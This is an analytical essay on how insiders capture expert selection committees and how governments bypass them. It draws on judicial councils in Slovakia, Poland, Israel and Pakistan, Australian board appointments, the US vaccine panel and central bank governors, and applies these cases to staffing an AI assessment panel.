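In *The theory of economic regulation*, the economist George Stigler (1971) gave the best-known account of how an industry comes to control public bodies. He argued that industries usually acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. A regulator can protect existing firms by keeping out new ones. For example, when Stigler wrote, the Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938.

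Voters put up with this partly because each of them loses so little. Suppose a rule costs 50 million people $2 a year each and gives five firms $16 million each. The public loses $100 million and the firms gain only $80 million, but nobody will study a rule for an afternoon to save $2, while each firm can profitably spend millions to defend it. Elections don't help much, because they are infrequent and people vote on many issues at once. A politician who opposes the rule therefore wins few votes and antagonizes five rich firms. Coglianese adds that voters who know little about a policy cannot punish the politicians who championed it.

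Stigler's evidence was weaker than his argument. His most vivid example was the weight limits on trucks in Texas and Louisiana in the early 1930s. Trucks that served two or more railroad stations, and so competed with the railroads for freight, could carry 7,000 pounds, while those that served only one could carry 14,000. Stigler also tested whether states licensed an occupation earlier if its members were more numerous or concentrated in large cities. The statistically significant results were all in the expected direction, but more than half of the results were not significant, and Stigler admitted that the results were not robust. A critique in ProMarket calls the analysis crude. According to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), the economist Sam Peltzman thought the theory fitted trucking and licensing but fitted less well with the environmental regulation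 then spreading.

The argument about incentives seems to apply well to selection committees. Few voters could name a committee member, while the people who hope to be selected, and the firms they would assess, have good reason to follow the committee's work. A government is one of the few other groups with the staff and the motive to compete for seats, so if the rules exclude it, everyone still competing may be an insider.

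Stigler would probably have expected a new committee to change little by itself. Economists often criticised the Interstate Commerce Commission for favouring the railroads, but Stigler thought it pointless to lecture the commissioners or the people who appointed them, because the commission would change only if its members' rewards no longer depended on serving the railroads. By the same reasoning, experts whose next jobs and grants will come from AI companies might treat those companies leniently, whoever selected the panel.

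### What would prove capture

Stigler inferred a regulation's purpose from its effects. If an industry gained, he concluded that the regulation was probably meant to help it. Carpenter and Moss object that almost any rule benefits someone, so anyone who looks for a winner will find one. An industry can gain by coincidence, through an official's mistake or as a by-product of good policy.

Their own three-part test for capture can be adapted to appointments. Suppose a selection committee fills twelve of a panel's forty seats with employees of AI companies. Critics would first need to say what mix of members the panel's mandate called for, in enough detail that others could dispute it. They would then need to show that the committee departed from that mix, perhaps by comparing the candidates it chose with those it rejected. Finally, they would need evidence that companies caused the departure,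 for example by lobbying the committee or offering its members jobs. Twelve industry seats would be a reason to investigate, but would not establish any of these points.

Selector skew would not count as capture under this test if it were unintentional. It also needs a different remedy from capture, because a ban on lobbying would do nothing to reduce it.

Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off abolishing or replacing the regulation, from weak capture, where the regulation does less good than it could but is still worth having. Applying this distinction to a selection committee means comparing it with whoever would otherwise make the appointments. A committee that leans somewhat towards industry could still be better than a minister who appoints party donors.

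### Councils run by judges

Judicial councils are a common example of insiders controlling appointments. These bodies typically help to select judges, and many also promote and discipline them. International organisations have recommended that judges hold at least half the seats, to keep politicians from dominating the courts. But judges may then come to fear the senior judges who control promotions instead of the minister.

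Garoupa and Ginsburg's *Guarding the Guardians* compared judicial councils in 121 countries. It tested whether the share of members who were judges, or whether the council had strong powers, was linked to four measures of judicial independence and quality. Neither feature had a statistically significant effect on any of the four after controlling for national income and whether the country had a common-law system. Among countries that seemed to have adopted a council after 1996, the World Bank's rating for the rule of law had fallen in 39 and risen in 27 by 2005.

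These results are good evidence that councils don't reliably improve courts, but weaker evidence that they do nothing. A comparison between countries can miss a modest effect, especially with measures this rough. The fall in ratings is even harder to interpret, because countries may have created councils when their courts were already in trouble.

A later study, *Institutions of Independence* (2026), is more favourable to judges. It examines whether governments in 47 European and neighbouring countries complied with court rulings between 1945 and 2025. Councils promoted compliance only where judges dominated them, the councils had real powers and the country's politics were transparent. Governments complied less where politicians dominated the council. *Failed Expectations* similarly finds that councils can improve judicial systems that already work quite well but rarely change the others.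 A majority of judges may therefore help against a government while offering little protection against the judges who lead the council.

### How Slovakia's judges lost control to their leaders

Slovakia is a clear example of that second problem. In the 1990s, under Prime Minister Vladimír Mečiar, parliament elected new judges for four years and then decided whether they could stay. The country created a judicial council in 2002, while preparing to join the European Union. In *Capturing the Judiciary from Inside*, Spáč, Šipulová and Urbániková trace what happened next, using laws, court decisions, the council's records and earlier research, especially a 2016 book by the legal scholar David Kosař.

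The council had eighteen seats. The chief justice chaired it, judges elected eight members, and the government, parliament and the president each chose three. This was supposed to balance judges and politicians, but the politicians could choose judges too, and half of their 40 nominees up to 2017 were judges. Judges held twelve seats at first and fifteen or sixteen by 2009.

In 2006, Štefan Harabin, who had been chief justice under Mečiar, became minister of justice. Over three years, he replaced the presidents of 35 of the 62 district and regional courts. Three of the new court presidents also sat on the council. In 2009, while Harabin was still minister, the council elected him chief justice, which also made him its chairman. Some of those who voted owed their seats or promotions to him.

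At least fifteen judges then faced disciplinary proceedings that looked like retaliation. One common charge was delay, which was widespread in Slovak courts, but Harabin's supporters seldom faced serious punishment for similar conduct. Kosař calls this selective accountability. Four Supreme Court judges who sat on the council received bonuses of between €50,000 and €70,000 in 2009, more than doubling their annual pay. Of about 1,300 judges, 105 signed a statement of protest.

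*(No) Ghost in the Shell* (Šipulová and Spáč, 2024) describes a district judge who wrote to the country's president to complain about conditions in the courts. The president forwarded the letter to the head of the judge's court, who began disciplinary proceedings. A panel suspended the judge for two years, and the suspension ended before the case reached the appeal court.

This seems to come much closer to Carpenter and Moss's standard than a tie alone does. The public interest required even-handed discipline, critics received harsher treatment than allies, and the people responsible acted deliberately. Carpenter and Moss define capture in terms of industry, but they accept that other groups can capture a public body.

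It is less clear that the council's independence from politicians was to blame. Harabin returned to power as a minister, and Šipulová and Spáč find that parliamentary majorities almost always got the chief justice they wanted. Politicians and senior judges were often allies, and giving judges a majority on the council did not prevent this. But *Capturing the Judiciary from Inside* reports no evidence that anyone used discipline or promotion in this way during the 1990s, when the ministry was in charge. The government had other means then, and in 1997 it refused, without giving a reason, to renominate twelve judges.

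Slovakia's council also had more power than a selection committee usually does. Most of the known retaliation there involved discipline, pay and changes to judges' duties, whereas Pakistan's commission only chose new judges. A committee with no power over people after their appointment has far fewer ways to reward or punish them.

### Openness was not enough

In Slovakia, almost a fifth of judges had a relative working in the judiciary in 2012. A 2011 reform had opened vacancies to all qualified lawyers, with written exams and an interview before a five-member committee. *Let's Judge the Judges* (Spáč, Šimalčík and Šípoš, 2018) reports that courts had to publish candidates' CVs, letters and family ties. From 2014 they also had to post recordings of the interviews. Only the committee's votes and the psychological tests stayed secret.

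The share of new judges with relatives in the judiciary did not fall. Researchers who examined 126 selection procedures between 2012 and 2015 found that committees dominated by judges preferred candidates who knew a committee member or were related to a judge. Favouritism is the obvious explanation, though judges' children may also be better prepared for the exams. Šipulová and Spáč suggest that the committees wanted people who shared the judiciary's values and habits. They also point out that each court's president set up its selection committee and could therefore influence who won.

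Politicians originally nominated three members of each committee, and judicial bodies nominated two. In 2014, the Constitutional Court ruled that this breached the separation of powers, and parliament gave judicial bodies the majority. After the 1990s, the court had good reason to fear political control, but its ruling strengthened the insiders whom the reform was supposed to restrain.

The worst consequences came to light after the murder of the journalist Ján Kuciak in 2018. Investigators found networks through which businessmen sought to influence court cases, and police eventually arrested more than twenty judges. In one leaked message, a deputy justice minister told a businessman that a particular judge owed her career to the deputy minister and that it was time for the judge to repay the debt. The deputy minister had nominated two of the five members of the committee that selected the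 judge in 2013. The deputy minister had once been a judge herself, so it is hard to say whether this was influence by politicians or by insiders.

Most of the judges on the council argued that it had no power to respond. Šipulová and Spáč studied the seven meetings at which the council discussed the scandal between 2019 and 2022, and found that some judges wanted the council to act. The largest judges' association suspended its accused members within two weeks of the first mass arrests.

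### Bankers and the Reserve Banks

The US central bank includes twelve regional Reserve Banks, which supervise many of the commercial banks in their districts. By law, industry holds seats on each Reserve Bank's nine-member board of directors, which chooses that Reserve Bank's president. The commercial banks that belong to the system, called member banks, elect most of the directors.

| Class of director | Seats | Who chooses them | Whom they represent | Vote on the president since 2010 |
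|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | Member banks | Member banks | No |
| B | 3 | Member banks | The public | Yes |
| C | 3 | Board of Governors in Washington | The public | Yes |

Until 2010 all nine directors voted, although the Board of Governors had to approve their choice. Bankers therefore helped choose an official who would supervise their own banks. This became harder to defend after the financial crisis of 2008, and the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 took the vote away from Class A directors, who represent the bankers. The Senate had earlier passed a version that would have let the US president appoint the head of the New York bank, but the final law left that out.

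Congress did not need proof that bankers had captured a Reserve Bank to do this. Carpenter and Moss's test is for claims that capture has happened, and it would be a poor rule for deciding who should vote on a committee. A conflict of interest can justify taking away someone's vote even if that person has done nothing wrong, just as a judge should step aside from a relative's case.

The change was modest because member banks still elect the Class B directors, who have three of the six remaining votes. These directors cannot work for a bank, but a bank can vote for someone it expects to be sympathetic. A director's class was also an imperfect guide to their interests. The chairman of the New York Reserve Bank, who led the search for its president in 2009, was a Class C director and also sat on the board of Goldman Sachs. It is hard to tell whether the reform changed who became president, because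 the Board of Governors could refuse a candidate both before and after the reform.

### How exposed AI expertise is

Insiders can take over a selection committee more easily if the field is small, the profession chooses the committee's members, the committee deliberates in secret, and candidates depend on the industry for data, jobs or grants. The AI field has some of these weaknesses.

The number of applicants to the UN Panel suggests that the field is not small, but far fewer people have worked on the most advanced models, and the same people serve on different bodies. A selection committee that needed several specialists in testing such models would probably know many of the candidates personally.

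AI researchers have no equivalent of the bar associations that fill seats on some American nominating commissions. Stigler noticed that scientists, engineers and college teachers were largely unlicensed, and suggested that entry to an occupation is hard to control when its market is national. The market for AI researchers is international, so a single association is unlikely to control entry to it. But governments would create a role similar to that of the bar associations if they gave scientific academies or universities seats on a committee.

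Whoever designs the committee can choose what to keep secret, as the UN did when it kept its reviewers anonymous. Slovakia's experience suggests that publishing information about the candidates may achieve little if the votes stay secret.

Dependence on industry is a major weakness of the AI field. *The growing influence of industry in AI research* (Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson, 2023) reports that about 70 per cent of new AI PhDs took jobs in industry in 2020, up from 21 per cent in 2004. It also reports that US government agencies outside defence allocated $1.5 billion to AI in 2021, while industry spent more than $340 billion worldwide. The sums cover different kinds of spending, but the gap is too large for that to matter much. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* found that companies produced nearly 90 per cent of notable AI models in 2024, up from about 60 per cent in 2023.

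Academics may also depend on these companies. A professor may consult for one, rely on its computing power or hope that it will hire their students. Companies also decide which outsiders can study their unreleased models, so a researcher who needs that access has a reason to stay on good terms with them. A rule that excludes only current employees would miss all these ties. The figures are less informative about the economists, lawyers and social scientists whom an assessment body also needs, and whose careers depend less on AI companies.

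### What it costs to exclude insiders

The strongest reason to include insiders is that they may be the only people able to judge candidates' competence. A committee of diplomats would struggle to tell a leading expert on AI safety testing from someone who merely has an impressive CV. It might rely on fame or job titles, which would favour people whom large companies and rich universities had already promoted. Excluding everyone with a tie to industry could also leave a panel without knowledge of how companies build and test their models.

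This is a good argument for consulting insiders, but a weaker one for giving them most of the votes. Bankers still sit on the boards of the Reserve Banks, where they can share their views on candidates for president with the other directors. An AI selection committee could likewise ask company researchers for written assessments of candidates' technical work, and let people with no stake in the outcome choose among the qualified candidates.

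Separating the two tasks would not remove insiders' influence. A reviewer who wanted to keep out a critic could unfairly describe their work as careless, and a lay committee might not notice. The committee could ask for opinions from several people with different employers, since a Google researcher and a university critic of Google are unlikely to share the same bias. Varied opinions would help less with prejudices the whole field shares, such as a belief that only computer scientists understand AI.

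## How governments get round a selection committee

A selection committee needs protection from governments as well as from insiders. A government that has lost direct control of appointments can appoint people the committee did not recommend, fill the committee with its own supporters, rewrite the rules, or dismiss the people already chosen. Governments in Australia, Canada, Poland, Israel, Pakistan and the United States have all used at least one of these methods since 2006, and some faced much worse consequences for it than others.

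### Ignoring the list

The Australian government appoints most of the board members of the country's two national public broadcasters, the ABC and SBS. In 2008 it set up a panel to screen the applicants. According to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Nomination Panel for ABC and SBS Board Appointments*, the panel sends the minister at least three names for each vacancy, with an assessment comparing them. The minister can still appoint someone who isn't on the list, but has to give parliament the reasons.

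By February 2017 the panel had recommended eight people, including a former managing director of SBS. The communications minister, Mitch Fifield, instead appointed Vanessa Guthrie, who chaired the mining industry's main lobby group and whom the panel had not recommended. A freedom of information request revealed the names of some of those passed over two and a half years later, according to a news report republished by Mines and Communities (2019).

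Other appointments followed the same pattern. Documents obtained by Guardian Australia show that two people appointed to the ABC board since 2015 had never gone through the panel, and that the panel had considered two more but not recommended them (2018 article, reposted on John Menadue's website). In 2019 the government passed over three recommended candidates and made Ita Buttrose the ABC's chair, according to Crikey (2021). Buttrose later criticised the government's total control over who joined the board, so people chosen personally by politicians do not always defer to them.

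The government had also tried to influence the panel itself. InDaily's *Govt appoints its friends to ABC panel* (2014) reported that two of the panel's four members were now Janet Albrechtsen, a conservative columnist, and Neil Brown, a former deputy leader of the governing Liberal Party. With three-year terms, they were probably still on the panel when it left Guthrie off its list. Sympathetic selectors may still care about competence, and two members cannot outvote the other two.

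A minister risked little by ignoring the panel's list, because doing so needed no vote in parliament and the public could not easily compare the appointee with the people on the list. After a minister appointed someone the panel had not recommended, a journalist writing in Inside Story asked to see its report. The department refused, and the journalist appealed, arguing that the report was not a confidential cabinet paper because the panel had written it for the minister. Requiring ministers to explain their decisions to parliament is a weak restraint if nobody can see whom the panel recommended.

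Unlike with the broadcasters, Australian ministers could choose the members of many other public boards without a selection panel. Lynelle Briggs, a former head of the public service commission, reviewed the system for the government and delivered the *Report of the Review into Public Sector Board Appointments Processes* (Briggs, 2023) in August 2023. Waldman and Gergis (2025), in *Briggs review leads to shakeup of public sector board appointments*, report that she looked at 200 appointments made under governments of both main parties. Both parties had given board seats to friends, sometimes to reward loyalty and sometimes to keep a board in line with government priorities. AAP reported that only 6 or 7 per cent of appointments could be called political, although ministers had made as many as half of them directly.

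The gap between those figures suggests that most ministers who choose freely choose someone unobjectionable. This makes patronage easy to hide, because a political appointment looks much like the many ordinary ones. The ABC appointments also suggest that an average over all boards is a poor guide to the boards a government cares about most.

The government published the review in December 2025, more than two years after receiving it, along with a new appointments framework. Waldman and Gergis expect the framework to make appointments more transparent. *Jobs for mates, by design*, an opinion article in Pearls and Irritations, criticises the framework for leaving ministers wide discretion and the government for abandoning the idea of putting the reforms into law. If that is right, a future minister can depart from the framework as easily as earlier ministers departed from the panel's lists.

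### Canada's long lists

Canadian governments have had less need to ignore their committees, because the committees rule out so few people. In 1988 Prime Minister Brian Mulroney set up judicial advisory committees to vet applicants for federal judgeships below the Supreme Court. According to Policy Options, they sorted candidates into "highly recommended", "recommended" and "unable to recommend", and the government then chose. This kind of committee produces a very long list, which in the shortlist model gives the government most of the power. If a committee rejects three of eleven candidates, the government can always appoint one of its own top four choices.

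*Judicial Selection in Canada* (Riddell, Hausegger and Hennigar, 2006) reports a study of appointments made between 1984 and 1988, before the committees existed. The study found that 48 per cent of the government's appointees had a partisan connection to the party in power. It was done partly so that later researchers could compare appointments made before and after the reform, according to *Exploring the Links between Party and Appointment* (Hausegger, Riddell and colleagues).

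Riddell, Hausegger and Hennigar (2008), in *Federal Judicial Appointments*, checked whether judges appointed between 1989 and 2003 had given money to a political party in the five years before their appointment. Almost a third had, and very few had given to any party except the one in power. Riddell and colleagues concluded that the committees had done little to limit patronage.

The figures of 48 and about 33 per cent can't be compared directly, because the earlier study counted party connections in general and the later one counted only donations. Donations miss people who campaigned for a party or advised it without giving money, so the real share of appointees with party ties after 1988 was probably higher than a third. The one-sidedness of the donations is better evidence than their number, because if lawyers gave to parties merely out of civic habit, more of the appointees should have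 given to the opposition.

Stephen Harper's Conservative government, which took office in 2006, also changed the committees. It added more federal nominees and a police representative, and made the judge on each committee a non-voting chair. An article on the University of Toronto Faculty of Law website names several judges with Conservative ties whom Harper then appointed or promoted, but says he was about as willing to use judicial appointments for patronage as the Liberal prime minister Jean Chrétien had been. Harper may have gained little in patronage from the change because the old committees had hardly limited it, but the new seats gave the government more say over which applicants passed the screening.

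### Refilling the committee in Poland

Poland's governing party, Law and Justice, took over the committee that selects the country's judges, the National Council of the Judiciary. It could not ignore the council, because the constitution lets the president appoint judges only on the council's motion. Fifteen of the council's 25 members have to be judges, and other judges had always elected them. The constitution requires these members to be chosen "from amongst" the judges but does not specify who chooses them. In December 2017 the party used this gap to give the choice to the Sejm, the lower house of parliament. It did so by an ordinary law because it lacked the two-thirds majority needed to amend the constitution.

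The same law ended the sitting judges' terms early, although the constitution sets those terms at four years. The Sejm chose fifteen replacements in March 2018, so the party had a new council about three months after passing the law. The council then nominated well over 2,000 judges.

Courts responded much more slowly. In November 2019 the EU's Court of Justice told Polish judges to decide for themselves whether the council was independent enough to choose members of the Supreme Court. It was concerned about the combination of features, including the early end to the old members' terms, and did not rule out a parliament electing a judicial council. Poland's Supreme Court decided the following month that the council was not independent.

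The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2021, in *Reczkowicz v. Poland*, that a chamber filled on the council's recommendation was not a lawful tribunal. In March 2022, in *Grzęda v. Poland*, it found that Poland had violated the rights of a judge who lost a council seat in 2018 and could not challenge the loss in court. The judge's term would have ended by then, and the ruling did not restore the seat.

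Rzeczpospolita's *Nowy szef KRS* (2026) reports that European judicial councils also expelled the council from their network because it was not independent of political power. Yet its judge-members stayed until their terms ran out in May 2026, two and a half years after Law and Justice lost its parliamentary majority. Parliament passed a bill in 2024 to let judges choose these members again, but the president, an ally of the former government, referred it to the Constitutional Tribunal instead of signing it.

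The new majority ended up using the power it had objected to. On 15 May 2026 the Sejm elected fifteen judges to the council, thirteen of them nominated by the governing coalition's parties, according to Rzeczpospolita's *143 uchwały w 100 dni* (2026). These judges may well be more independent than their predecessors, since a party does not necessarily control the judges it nominates. The council elected Dariusz Zawistowski, a Supreme Court judge who had led it once before, as its chair by 18 votes to 3. But the dispute over who may choose the council's members has continued after the government that began it. In Rzeczpospolita's *To nie jest żadna nowa KRS* (2026), the president's representative on the council maintained that someone might still have to settle whether part of the council had been validly elected.

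### Israel's delayed law

Israel's Judicial Selection Committee appoints every judge in the country. Its nine members were three Supreme Court justices, two representatives of the Israel Bar Association, two ministers and two members of the Knesset, Israel's parliament. Supreme Court appointments needed seven votes, so any three members could block a candidate. The justices could do this if they voted together, and so could the politicians.

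In January 2023, Benjamin Netanyahu's government proposed giving the governing coalition control of Israel's judicial selection committee. After months of mass protest it settled on a different version, which the Knesset passed by 67 votes to 1 in March 2025, with the opposition boycotting the vote. The Jerusalem Post's *High Court raises concerns over biased judges after committee overhaul* reports that two lawyers, one chosen by the coalition and one by the opposition, replace the Bar's representatives, and that a Supreme Court appointment needs support from both political camps but does not need the support of any of the three justices.

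On paper this divides power, because neither camp can appoint a Supreme Court justice alone. The justices worried mainly about what the two camps would do together. Isaac Amit, the court's president, warned that new judges would arrive with "chosen by the coalition" or "chosen by the opposition" written on their foreheads. If the camps cannot agree for a year and at least two seats are empty, the law requires each camp to propose three candidates, and the other must pick one of them.

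The shortlist model predicts that each camp could pad its list to get a candidate close to its favourite. A camp might therefore do better by refusing to compromise for a year than by agreeing on a moderate. Justice Yael Willner raised this concern at the hearing, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Knesset defends judicial appointments law in High Court filing*.

The law was to take effect only with the next Knesset, but it seems to have influenced appointments before then. There was already a dispute over convening the existing committee, and courts had vacancies. Justice Dafna Barak-Erez pointed out that anyone who expected to gain from the new rules had a reason to put off appointing Supreme Court justices under the old ones.

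All eleven justices heard the challenge to the law in June 2026, but the new Knesset may repeal the law before they rule. In the election of 27 October, Netanyahu's bloc fell to 53 of the Knesset's 120 seats. A bill to restore the old committee passed a preliminary vote on 18 November, by 67 to 47 according to the Jerusalem Post's *Israel's Knesset advances bills repealing Netanyahu's judicial overhaul laws*, or by 63 to 47 according to Israel National News' *Judicial reform laws headed for repeal* (2026). It passed its first reading on 30 November by 60 to 43, according to the Israeli news site Walla. Israel National News' *Bill to repeal change Judicial Selection Committee composition approved in committee* (2026) reports that a Knesset committee cleared it on 7 December for a final vote due that day.

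### Changing the constitution in Pakistan

Judges had dominated Pakistan's Judicial Commission since the 2010 reform. The constitution protected their position, so the government needed a two-thirds majority in both houses of parliament to change it. The government tried in September 2024 but gave up for lack of votes. After five weeks of bargaining with smaller parties, it passed the 26th Amendment on the night of 20 to 21 October. The amendment received 225 votes in the National Assembly, one more than required.

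For appointments to the Supreme Court, the commission now had thirteen members, only five of them judges. Four others were members of parliament, divided between government and opposition. The remaining four were the law minister, the attorney general, a lawyer from the bar council, and a woman or non-Muslim nominated by the speaker. The judges could no longer appoint anyone by themselves, and the government could win a vote without most of them if its own officials and a few other members supported it.

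The amendment also let politicians choose the chief justice. The post had gone automatically to the most senior judge, which is a crude way to find a good chief justice but left the government no say. A parliamentary committee could now pick any of the three most senior judges. Within two days it passed over the first two and chose Yahya Afridi.

A year later, in November 2025, parliament passed the 27th Amendment in under a week. The amendment created a Federal Constitutional Court and moved constitutional cases there from the Supreme Court. On Mehmood's evidence, the state had begun to lose these cases more often after 2010. The president appointed the new court's first judges on the prime minister's advice, and the Judicial Commission had no role. Two Supreme Court judges resigned in protest, including Mansoor Ali Shah, the senior judge passed over in 2024.

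The government had therefore found a way to change who decided its cases without removing any judges. The 2010 reform did have some effect, because the judges kept control of appointments for fourteen years. But a selection committee for one court offers little protection if the government can create another court and give it the same work.

### Dismissing the people already chosen

The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP), the vaccine panel whose new members a court suspended in March 2026, never had an independent selection committee; the US health secretary appoints its members. The case is still relevant because a government that can dismiss a panel can undo a selection committee's choices, and because ACIP, unlike the courts in the other cases, is a panel of scientific advisers.

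On 9 June 2025 Robert F. Kennedy Jr. dismissed all seventeen members of ACIP, the US vaccine advisory committee. Two days later he named eight replacements, far sooner than an open search could have found them. ACIP's terms were staggered, which normally forces a new government to wait before it can appoint a majority. Kennedy gave this wait, which would have lasted until 2028, as a reason for the dismissals.

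The new panel voted to weaken the recommendations for hepatitis B vaccines for newborns and for COVID-19 shots. In March 2026 Judge Brian Murphy set those votes aside and blocked thirteen of Kennedy's appointees from serving. *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy's vaccine panel appointments* (Raymond, 2026) reports that Murphy found some of them "distinctly unqualified" and held that Kennedy had ignored the law's requirement of a balanced panel. Moy had criticised this "fairly balanced" rule for leaving balance undefined. The vague rule was enough for a trial judge when the appointments were extreme, but the appeal judges have doubts about the block on the appointees and may overturn it.

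The administration appealed only that part of the ruling, not the parts that cancelled the panel's votes and a separate cut to the childhood vaccine schedule. Its lawyer said ACIP could not meet because a court might also block any new appointees. By October the panel had cancelled two meetings.

The ruling stopped Kennedy's panel from advising but did not restore the old one. An empty panel is a serious loss for doctors who rely on its advice, but it may matter less to a government that distrusted the panel. Similarly, a government that does not mind leaving a post vacant has more power over a shortlist.

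### What each method cost

| Case | What the government needed | Speed | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia, ABC board, 2017 | A minister's decision | Immediate | Bad publicity, much of it two years later |
| Canada, advisory committees, 2006 | A government decision | Less than a year after taking office | Criticism from legal scholars |
| Poland, judicial council, 2017 | An ordinary majority in parliament | Three months from law to new members | Years of adverse European rulings, expulsion from the European network |
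| Israel, selection committee, 2025 | An ordinary majority in parliament | More than two years to pass, then a delayed start | Mass protests, a constitutional challenge, a repeal bill |
| Pakistan, 26th Amendment, 2024 | Two thirds of both houses | Five weeks after a failed attempt | Concessions to smaller parties |
| United States, vaccine panel, 2025 | The health secretary's decision | Two days to first replacements | A lawsuit, cancelled votes, a panel unable to meet |

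Ignoring an advisory list was the easiest method, but it also gained the government the least each time, because a minister who bypasses the panel for one seat has to do so again for the next. Replacing the committee's members takes more effort at first, but the government can then influence every later appointment without overruling anyone. Poland's judicial council went on nominating judges for more than two years after the party that had changed its membership lost power.

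The American dismissals were as quick as the Australian appointments but provoked a lawsuit within weeks. One reason may be that the removal of seventeen scientists was public, whereas nobody outside the department could see whom Fifield had rejected in 2017. The plaintiffs could also show how the new panel had changed vaccine policy, in which doctors and parents have an obvious interest. Few people could claim to have been harmed by one broadcasting appointment that the selection committee had not recommended.

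Litigation usually came too late to stop a government from getting its way. Murphy's order came nine months after the dismissals, which is fast for these cases, and the judge in *Grzęda* waited four years. The amount of publicity did not predict the outcome either. Protests delayed and softened the Israeli law, but large protests in Poland in 2017 won only a few months' delay, when the president vetoed an earlier version of the Polish law.

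### The case for elected selectors

These governments made a serious argument that unelected people should not decide who holds public power. *Policy Options* paraphrased Harper's message to the legal profession as "you don't choose the judges, I do." Law and Justice called Polish judges a caste that chose its own members, and pointed out that Spain's parliament also elects the judges on its judicial council. Pakistan's government accused the courts of overreach. The courts had removed elected prime ministers, and the two main governing parties had already promised a constitutional court in 2006.

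Israel's government made the argument in the most detail. Yariv Levin, the justice minister, objected that the Bar's representatives had conflicts of interest, presumably because lawyers appear before the judges they help to choose. The Knesset's lawyers told the court that even if the new system produced less able judges, which they did not concede, parliament could decide that greater public trust and a more diverse bench justified the change. The government added that asking about a candidate's worldview is different from demanding loyalty.

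Some of this is right. Slovakia showed what can happen when senior judges control promotions, and critics of the Missouri Plan share Levin's complaint about lawyers. It is also reasonable for voters to have some influence over courts that can strike down laws their representatives have passed. But an argument for elected selectors does not necessarily support selectors chosen by the current majority. The repeal bill's explanatory notes, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Bill to repeal Judicial Selection Committee changes passes first reading*, express concern that judges would become identified with one political camp and lose the public's trust as a result.

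The way a government introduces its change is some evidence of its aims. A government that wants to strengthen democratic authority in general can share the new seats with the opposition and delay the change until after an election, which it might lose. The Israeli law did both. Poland's law ended the old members' terms at once, and Pakistan's government used its new power over the chief justice within two days. Levin does fairly well on this test, although he first sought a version that would have given the coalition control.

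Kennedy defended the removals partly by accusing the old ACIP of conflicts of interest with vaccine makers, and said that a clean sweep would restore public confidence. Conflicts of interest can be a good reason to remove an expert, but they are a poor reason to remove seventeen at once without examining each person's ties. They also do not explain why the replacements should be less qualified.

### Which legal protections slowed governments down

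A binding list prevents the easiest way around a committee, which is to ignore it. Australian ministers could ignore their panel because the law allowed it, while the Polish and Pakistani governments had to take over the committee first. The clearest contrast with Australia is Kansas, where opponents of the binding list had to ask voters to abolish the whole commission, and lost. But Canada's experience suggests that a list constrains the government only if it is short.

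Constitutional protection helped to the extent that the text was complete and amendments were hard to pass. Poland's constitution guaranteed judges fifteen seats but did not say who would choose them. Israel's Basic Laws, which serve as its constitution, can usually be changed by an ordinary majority, so they gave the committee little more protection than a statute would. Pakistan's two-thirds rule for amendments defeated the government once and then delayed it by five weeks. The same rule now protects the government's changes, because a later parliament will need two thirds to reverse them. In Israel, by contrast, the new majority could start on a repeal within weeks of the election.

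Staggered terms did not protect ACIP, because its members had no security against dismissal, and a government facing a three-year wait had more reason to dismiss everyone. Fixed terms also failed in Poland, where a new law cut them short. Staggering probably works only alongside a rule that members can be removed solely for serious misconduct or incapacity, with a court able to intervene quickly. None of these cases tests that combination properly. Attempts to remove central bankers are a better test, because central bankers often have such protection.

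The delay in Israel's law may have been the most effective restraint, although nobody seems to have intended it as one. The new committee could not start work until the next Knesset, so voters had a chance to replace the government before the law had much effect. Other laws could easily include a rule that changes to a selection committee take effect only after the next election. They would also need a rule for filling vacancies in the meantime, or a government could leave seats empty until the new committee could fill them.

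All these judgements rest on cases in which a government chose to interfere. Where strong rules deterred a minister from trying, there is no dispute to study, so these cases probably understate how effective such rules are.

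## Central banks: political appointments after legal independence

Since the 1980s, many governments have passed laws that leave interest rates to the central bank. Most have kept the power to choose its head. Central banks therefore show what politicians do when they lose control of a body's decisions but can still pick its members.

One practical reason governments gave up control of interest rates is that people are more likely to believe a promise of low inflation from an official who does not need votes. A government that makes this promise may be tempted to cut rates before an election to make the economy grow faster. If businesses and workers expect this, they raise prices and wages in advance, and the country ends up with higher inflation and no lasting growth.

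Legal independence doesn't remove politicians' temptation to influence the central bank. Politicians who lose one way of getting what they want may look for another, which Ioannidou, Lambert and colleagues (2025) call the "seesaw effect" in *(In)dependent Central Banks*. The obvious alternative, which the ally principle also predicts, is to appoint a governor (most countries' title for the head of the central bank) who already agrees with them.

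### How researchers identify a political appointment

Ioannidou and colleagues studied 317 appointments in 57 countries between 1985 and 2020. They used biographies, press coverage and expert opinion to judge whether each was politically motivated.

In the biographies, they looked for governors who had come straight from a government job, shared the ruling party's politics or had relatives in it. Shared politics was the most common tie, at 45 per cent of appointments, followed by a government job at 27 per cent and family at 3 per cent. About 44 per cent of governors had no such tie. They then searched major English-language newspapers for articles published within three months of each appointment. The coverage portrayed roughly three in eight appointments as political. They also asked 587 academic economists about the governors of their own countries. The 262 who replied considered 61 per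 cent of the governors politically independent when they took office.

An appointment's score is the share of these three tests that it passes. For example, a governor who had no ties and no bad press but whom the economists distrusted would score two thirds. The average score was 0.55, with 0.60 in rich countries and 0.48 in developing ones. Only 32 per cent of appointments passed every test.

The score measures a governor's reputation better than loyalty, because the economists answered in 2020, when some of them were judging appointments from decades earlier and already knew how the governor had behaved. Ties can also mislead, because a governor with friends in one government may be independent of the next one and unwelcome to it. Yannis Stournaras had recently been finance minister when he became governor of the Bank of Greece in 2014, which counts as a tie to the government. Yet the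 Greek authorities also prosecuted his wife, which many observers saw as an attempt to make him resign. A court eventually found her not guilty.

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper *The Macroeconomic Consequences of Undermining Central Bank Independence* uses a broader definition. Bolhuis, Mano and Thorell (2026) examined 132 changes of governor in 28 economies between 2000 and 2024. They first set aside changes that followed the normal rules without reports of government displeasure or favouritism. All three then read the news coverage of the rest and excluded governors who left because of a personal scandal.

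Fifty of the 132 changes were classed as political. The share was 48 per cent in emerging markets and 13 per cent, or five cases, in advanced economies. Eleven of the 28 countries had no political changes, while in four others at least three quarters of the changes were political.

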